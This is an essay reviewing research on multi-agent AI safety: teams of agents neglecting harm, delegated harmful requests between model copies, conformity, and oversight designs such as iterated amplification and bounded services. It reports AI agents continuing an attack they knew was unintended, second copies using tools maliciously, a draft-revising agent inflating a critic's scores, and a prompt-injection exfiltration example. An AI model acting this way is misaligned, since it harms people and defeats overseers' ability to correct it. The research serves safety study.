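Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

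### Repairs that didn't work

Srinivasan and colleagues tried the obvious remedies. They had agents review each other's work, gave each coder its own reviewer, or made the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to check the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably made the organisation do as well as one agent alone. A group chat helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and give one agent responsibility for the whole system, with the authority to change any part of it.

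The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. A language model read the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. In ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed harm in only about 27 percent of sepsis runs and 7 percent of news runs.

On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap was only 4 points. On the news task, the gap was 12 points overall and 10 among runs that were alike in these ways. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore explain most of the sepsis gap but little of the news gap. The researchers observed these behaviours and didn't assign them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused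 the difference.

### A test by another team

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, tested six models on 49 harmful requests. Each model first answered alone. Then one copy received the request and could pass instructions to a second copy, which saw only those instructions.

| Model | Fully complied alone | Second copy fully carried out its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% |
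| Kimi-K2.5 | 24% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% |

Delegation made four models look worse and two look better. The first copy of Claude refused 71 percent of the requests, so few harmful instructions reached the second copy.

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing. The second column counts any instructions the second copy carried out in full, even if the first copy had rewritten the request to remove the harm, as GPT-5 did for 69 percent of requests. The first copy also faced pressure, such as a deadline, that the single agent didn't. The result for DeepSeek is harder to dismiss, because its first copy passed on the harmful intent in 65 percent of cases. When Ying and colleagues gave the second copy simulated tools, it used them maliciously in 65 percent of cases with DeepSeek, 35 percent with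 GPT-5 and none with Claude.

One fix, called accountability tracing, cut DeepSeek's harmful delegation from 65 to 6 percent but backfired with GPT-5, whose second copy fully carried out its instructions 53 percent of the time, up from 37 percent.

### When the group settles on the wrong opinion

Agents can also change one another's behaviour without dividing up any work. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports simulations with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from immigration policy to cats versus dogs. The researchers repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what every other agent supported and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and couldn't see its own earlier choice.

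For almost all the models and opinions, one formula closely matched the probability that an agent would choose opinion A:

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, h measures the model's own preference for A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

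When β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent facing an evenly divided group chooses A 69 percent of the time, and a large group that starts evenly divided ends up with about 99 percent supporting A. But if fewer than about 28 percent support A at the start, the group settles with about 94 percent supporting B. Each agent still prefers A, but the majority for B outweighs that preference. If the preference were strong enough for agents in an evenly divided group to choose A more than about 74 percent of the time, the majority for B couldn't last.

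More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs allowed this kind of trap for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30 percent for the OpenAI model. The trap can also persist after its cause is removed. In one experiment, a group of 50 agents switched sides when 35 agents that never changed their minds were added, and didn't switch back after those agents were gone. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents couldn't produce a lasting change.

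In this study, "aligned" means only that agents follow their model's default opinion. A group that would favour cats from an even split but ends up supporting dogs counts as misaligned, though it does no harm. The agents also had no information except other agents' opinions, so following the majority wasn't obviously a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that agents conform, but it shows little about how often conformity leads to harmful actions.

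Other studies examine what happens to the minority view. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers repeated a wrong answer until some agents gave in. The agents' internal activity still contained the intermediate fact that leads to the right answer, though this doesn't show that they believed it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found conformity of 55 to 65 percent in groups of 10 to 40 agents, but its dissenters had instructions to fit in.

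*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) calculates when discussion can still rescue a group whose majority is wrong. Agents must withhold their dissent less often than

c* = γ / (γ + a)

where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves and a is the rate at which they come to accept an answer they had only stated. If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, discussion can't overturn the wrong majority once agents withhold dissent more than 40 percent of the time. A consultancy that stops emailing its dissenters has much the same problem, because objections that nobody reads can't correct anyone.

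Conformity may already have contributed to a real hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that agents recognised that the attack was outside what people had intended but continued. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". It also gave the task being impossible as a reason, so its peers' behaviour may not have been decisive.

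### Were the parts aligned?

Großmann correctly objects that none of these studies started with perfectly aligned agents. When Opus 4.1 worked alone and didn't refuse, its proposals averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics. The models that Ying and colleagues tested fully complied with 14 to 31 percent of harmful requests before any delegation. Some of the harm in teams may therefore come from faults that single agents already had, which have more chances to appear in a team.

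The studies still matter in practice, since no company has perfectly aligned agents to deploy. But their results may not apply to most work, because the researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. In the later version of the news task, the program had to recommend 50 articles with no more than 5 percent misinformation, but only 45 of the test articles were genuine, so no full list could meet the safety target.

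These teams also probably weren't pursuing a goal of their own. The client had asked for profit, and narrow tasks, unread objections and careless reviews explain why the teams pursued it so single-mindedly. Blocking one unethical strategy to see whether another replaced it would better test whether a team was an agent in Jørgensen and colleagues' formal sense, but the researchers didn't do this.

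### What changes when people join the team

None of these experiments put a person in the chain. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on groups of people, of AI agents and of both, and treats the question of which findings carry over to mixed groups as largely open. When people can see one another's estimates, their opinions also become more alike and their collective error can rise. But people usually differ more than copies of one model do, so a mixed team has a better chance of including someone who notices a problem.

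People can also go outside the official channels. The OpenAI researcher who noticed goblins could ask colleagues to look for them, and Frances Haugen could take Facebook's documents to the press. An agent in the consultancy could reach only the colleagues on its contact list.

The loss of constraints probably carries over best to mixed pipelines, because it depends more on how managers divide the work than on who does it. A rater who compares a few answers has no more information about the finished chatbot than a coding agent has about the finished recommender. Replacing some of the agents with people wouldn't help much if those people had equally narrow jobs.

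The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, as one of the properties that a group can lack even when all its members have it. If a manager at the bank had told one agent in the consultancy to stop, that agent might have obeyed at once, and the other agents could have finished the proposal without it.

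## Designs meant to make the whole trustworthy

Stopping one agent does little good if the others carry on, so some researchers have tried to design whole systems that people could trust. Paul Christiano's proposal is meant to keep every part working towards what one person wants. Eric Drexler would keep each part so limited that no overall agent forms. *Artificial Organisations* describes a system whose parts check one another because they are expected to be wrong often.

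### A person with many copies of a model

RLHF works only if raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for questions too big for one person to judge.

One example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A planner asks one copy of a model which design would be more useful, another which would cost less, and a third what could go wrong. She can split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Then she weighs the answers and chooses a design, which involves value judgements such as how much a saving today is worth compared with one in thirty years.

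Engineers train a new model to give the answer that the planner and her copies reached together, without the intermediate questions. The planner then works with copies of the new model, which can handle harder questions than the old one, and the cycle repeats. At first the model answers at random, so the planner does all the work herself. But if every question splits into ten smaller ones and the model has learned to handle three levels of splitting, one answer from it does the work of 1,111 people (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000).

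The model has to learn the planner's goals from how she splits questions and combines the results, while also learning to be competent. Nothing outside this process scores the answers, so the method in its purest form needs no reward model. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important uses would learn a reward from the team's judgements and train the next model to maximise it. That would bring back the risk that a model finds high-scoring answers that nobody wants.

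### What a 1 percent loss does

The argument that the final model will be aligned works like a proof by induction:

1. The first useful model imitates a well-meaning person, so it is aligned.
2. If a model is aligned, a well-meaning person working with copies of it forms an aligned team.
3. If the team is aligned, a new model that imitates the team is aligned too.

Repeating the second and third steps gives an aligned model at every later stage, however capable it becomes, but only if neither step ever loses anything.

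Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of introducing some misalignment, and nothing later removes it. If the losses are independent, the chance that the model is still aligned after n steps is

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If each step loses 1 percent, 60.5 percent remains after 50 steps. Each round of amplification contains two steps, so 50 rounds would leave 36.6 percent. To keep 95 percent after 50 steps, each step could lose only about 0.1 percent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the same formula for chains of reasoning that succeed only if every step does.

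The loss at the second step could easily be larger, because the person relies on several copies at once. If she combines ten answers, each with a 1 percent chance of being bad, and one bad answer spoils the result, the team fails 9.6 percent of the time.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of calculation for a chain of agents assumes that errors are independent and equally likely, and that no agent compensates for an earlier agent's error. But models from the same family often share biases. If all the errors came from one shared blind spot that ruined either every step or none, 99 percent of chains would be unaffected. Correlated errors can therefore make a long chain safer than the calculation implies, but they make its failures harder to repair.

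The obvious fix is to have several copies of the model answer each step and take a vote. If each copy is wrong 1 percent of the time, a majority of three independent copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and 98.5 percent of 50-step chains finish without an error. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the number of votes needed per step grows slowly with the length of the chain. If each step has at most ten possible wrong answers, and the right answer is at least 50 percentage points more likely than any of them, 87 votes per step are enough to keep a 50-step chain's failure rate below 1 percent, and 166 are enough for a million steps. According to the essay *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a system called MAKER used voting to complete a million steps with no errors, though a program could check its answers definitively.

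Voting is less helpful for a transit plan, since two good plans may have little in common. It also fails when the copies share a weakness. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a clever argument that persuades a copy of himself to sabotage the work. Ten copies that hear the same argument will all be persuaded, so a vote among them won't prevent the sabotage.

### Repairing small errors

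In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano gives another reason to hope that small losses won't add up. He argues that a model doesn't need to share a person's values exactly, as long as it is corrigible in a broad sense, which includes helping the person notice and fix its mistakes. A model's estimate of what the planner wants can be slightly wrong but still include her preference for a successor with a better estimate. The model would then try to build a successor that fits her wishes more closely.

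Suppose each new model repairs half the error it inherits and then adds one unit of its own. The total stays below two units no matter how many models follow, but without the repairs it would reach 50 units after 50 models. Christiano accepts that a large enough error could destroy a model's willingness to be corrected, and the repairs would then stop.

This means the induction has to preserve a readiness to accept correction instead of perfect agreement. That requirement is more plausible, but models don't meet it automatically, because a model can only repair a fault that it recognises as one. OpenAI's models, for example, passed on their goblins without correcting them.

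### Good people who can't see the whole

The main objection to iterated amplification is that a person's good intentions affect only what she understands. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His replies make sense to the people outside, but he doesn't understand them. If the rulebook produced a threat, he would copy it out as carefully as any other reply.

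A very large team could be in the same position. Thousands of decent people might each spend a day on one small question, and their answers might add up to a plan that none of them could understand. If the plan were harmful, none of them would approve of it, but they wouldn't know they had helped to make it. Good behavior in the first rounds of training wouldn't show that the whole system is trustworthy either, because a weak model may behave well only because it has no opportunity to do harm.

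Christiano's answer depends on how the work is divided. If every question splits into pieces that a person can understand, and she can also understand how the answers fit together, then someone can object at each step. This seems realistic for some kinds of work. An accountant can approve a large budget by checking each department's figures and the final addition. It is much less clear that people could divide up the work of inventing a new branch of mathematics, where the hard part may be seeing what the pieces are.

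### Tests of splitting questions

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks. In one, a table assigns each number from 1 to 64 a number in the same range, and the task is to find where a starting number leads after, say, 40 lookups. A solver can ask one copy of the model where the first 20 lookups lead, then ask another copy where 20 more lead from there.

The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, and they needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A model was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated, and teams made slightly more mistakes on harder questions than the model made on the easier questions they relied on.

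However, a short program split the questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can split real ones. Ought (2020), a non-profit research organisation, came closer to testing this. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

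There were 24 true claims and 25 false ones. With the most favourable settings for combining the judges' estimates, which the researchers chose afterwards, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. Its accuracy was 69 percent, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim. Under another reasonable setting, accuracy fell to 59 percent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

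Information can disappear when people divide up a text. In one failure, the false claim that a film was about high-school activists was supported with quotations from a review that called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the characters were immature adults, partly because one had finished college. But no short quotation made that clear, so the second expert had nothing decisive to show the judge. More judges wouldn't have helped, because they wouldn't have had the review either.

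The experiment was small, and Ought expected larger arguments and better instructions to improve the results. There is some evidence for the basic assumption that a person with a model can do better than either alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI systems, cites a 2022 study that found this for question answering, and other work in which the benefit depended heavily on the task.

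### Services that finish and stop

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether highly capable AI has to be an agent. He treats intelligence as a capacity to perform tasks, which a system can have without being anything like a mind. In his view, a large collection of AI services could give society very broad abilities. One service might design a chip, another test it and a third plan the factory, each with a set task, a budget and a deadline. A service that has delivered its result has nothing further to pursue. Such services could even improve AI itself, with people choosing which improvements to adopt.

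Drexler's proposal avoids the hardest part of iterated amplification, because no goal has to persist through fifty rounds of training. But agency can arise from the connections between services, as it did with the actor and the critic. Limiting how long each service runs doesn't prevent this. A script that starts a one-minute service every minute will run it 525,600 times a year, and if each run leaves a file for the next, the system has a memory that lasts longer than any single run.

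An agent can arise without anyone intending to build one. The clinic's retraining program could consist entirely of services that each finish a job and stop, but managers have a commercial reason to connect such services in a loop, because they then don't have to pass results along by hand.

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues develop a similar idea in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, with more attention to the connections. They call an agent bounded with respect to a set of goals if limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions stop it from achieving all of them perfectly, or without giving something up. They propose building capable systems from agents that engineers have deliberately limited.

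An example of two chess programs shows that the choice of limit matters. One program looks up positions in a stored table, so more memory helps it. The other calculates ahead, so more thinking time helps it. Cutting the first program's thinking time would therefore do very little to restrain it.

Limits can also separate abilities that are dangerous in combination. Hyland and colleagues say that an office assistant shouldn't have access to private data and untrusted web pages while also being able to send messages outside the company. Otherwise a malicious web page could instruct it to send the data to a stranger. Splitting these abilities among three agents helps only if the agents can't pass such instructions to one another. Hyland and colleagues therefore also propose restricting what each agent may accept and return, and recording where information came from.

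Hyland and colleagues discuss the objection that a group of limited agents may be harder to predict than one model. They reply that people can read the messages between agents, whereas a large model's inner workings are hard to interpret. This is an advantage if the messages mean what they seem to mean and somebody has time to read them. They also recognise that a coordinator with access to everything would recreate the single powerful agent the design was meant to avoid. They recommend giving coordinators narrow powers, using several where possible, and referring decisions that affect safety to people.

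It argues for a research programme but doesn't test it against a single large model. The experiments on AI organisations give some reason to doubt this approach, because their most reliable remedy was an agent with authority over the whole system. That is close to the all-powerful coordinator Hyland and colleagues want to avoid. Narrow limits on an agent reduce the damage it can do but also make it less likely to notice damage elsewhere.

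A system can also be unsafe without an overall agent. Nothing in Uber's test programme seems to have pursued a goal of its own, but one of its cars killed someone. Drexler's approach addresses the danger of a system that resists correction, so it also needs something like Leveson's safety constraints to deal with ordinary accidents.

### A writer, a fact-checker and a critic

Auditors, blind reviewers and courts exist because people make mistakes and sometimes cheat. *Artificial Organisations* applies the same principle to AI agents, and starts from the economist Herbert Simon's work on organisations. In a parable Simon published in 1962, two craftsmen make watches with 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever someone interrupts him. The other builds units of ten parts that hold together, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If each part brings a 1 percent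 chance of interruption, the first finishes a watch in about one attempt in 23,000, while the second finishes about 90 percent of his units at the first try. A small loss at each step is tolerable if someone can check the work at intervals and redo only the latest piece.

William Waites, a researcher at the University of Southampton, built a system of seven AI agents that write documents from sources. Three of them do most of the work:

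| Agent | Job | Can it read the sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Writes and revises the draft | Yes |
| Corroborator | Checks every claim against the sources | Yes |
| Critic | Scores the argument from 0 to 100 | No |

If the Corroborator finds an unsupported claim, it labels the draft "fabricated" and returns it. Otherwise the draft goes to the Critic, which returns it if it scores below a threshold, usually 85. The Critic can't read the sources, because a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may forgive a draft that explains it badly. Human reviewers can break rules like this, for instance by looking up the author of an anonymous paper, but the Critic has no function for opening the sources, so it couldn't read them even if told to.

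Waites reports that the system completed 69 percent of 474 writing tasks. The Corroborator labelled 52 percent of the 733 documents it judged as fabricated. In 98 tasks with full records, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. A completed task cost about 29 cents.

In one case, the Composer had to summarise a body of research using only the record of a partly failed search. It first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. A plain list of titles passed the Corroborator, but the Critic scored it 28. The Composer then refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives, which scored 85. Waites describes this refusal as uninstructed, but the Composer's standing instructions forbade fabrication, so it may partly have been obeying them late.

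The other figures don't show how well the checks work. Rejecting documents at random could also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites takes as a sign of genuine quality control. Measuring the Corroborator's accuracy would require testing it on documents with known errors. The rising scores come from the Critic, which the Composer had been revising its drafts to satisfy, so the scores could rise without the drafts getting better. OpenAI's A/B tests of its flattering update had the same weakness.

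Waites acknowledges that two comparisons are missing. In one, a single agent would fill all the roles. In the other, the Critic would be told to ignore the sources but could still access them. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the agents and how much from revising a draft four times. In Srinivasan and colleagues' software teams, extra reviewers didn't reliably close the gap with a single agent.

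The separation also has a drawback. Because the Critic can't see the sources, the Corroborator is the only check for invented facts. If it misses a tenth of bad drafts and the Composer submits four drafts without fixing the problem, the chance that at least one gets through is 34 percent. If two independent checkers with that miss rate both had to approve, the chance would be about 4 percent. But Waites's agents all used models from the same family, and two such checkers might well miss the same things.

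There is better evidence that opposed agents can help a weak judge. *Artificial Organisations* cites a 2018 experiment by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, in which a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two debating programs chose the pixels. But each digit had one right answer, which is seldom true of an ethical question about a loan or a news feed.

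### What each design needs from people

| | Iterated amplification | Bounded services | Separate duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | One person's goal at every level | No goal belonging to the whole | Reliable results from unreliable parts |
| **What people must do** | Split questions well and judge the answers | Set limits and watch the connections | Set the rules and settle disputes |
| **Who can stop it** | The person in charge, if every copy defers to her | Whoever controls the calls between services | The checkers for one draft, the user for the task |

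Iterated amplification depends the most on good human judgement, because any bad judgement becomes part of what the next model learns. But to save effort, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict how the person would split questions and combine answers, and used it to produce most of the training data. A person who would have stopped at a disturbing answer can't do so if this model is responding in her place. Engineers could reduce this problem by sending her a random sample of the questions and any on which several predictions of her response disagree.

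With bounded services, the power to stop the system lies mostly outside the services. If a manager at the clinic shuts down the drafting service, the script can start a new one a minute later. She has to be able to stop the script and discard the stored results that a later version might learn from, as OpenAI did with its goblin examples.

The system of separate duties assumes the worst about its parts, but it relied heavily on one person. Waites chose the direction of the work, corrected errors and settled disputes between agents. Users decided when a task was finished and could also abandon it. Sixty of the 474 tasks ended early, some because a user cancelled them, so this power was in regular use. The Corroborator and the Critic could reject any number of drafts, but like InstructGPT's raters, they could not stop the process that produced them.
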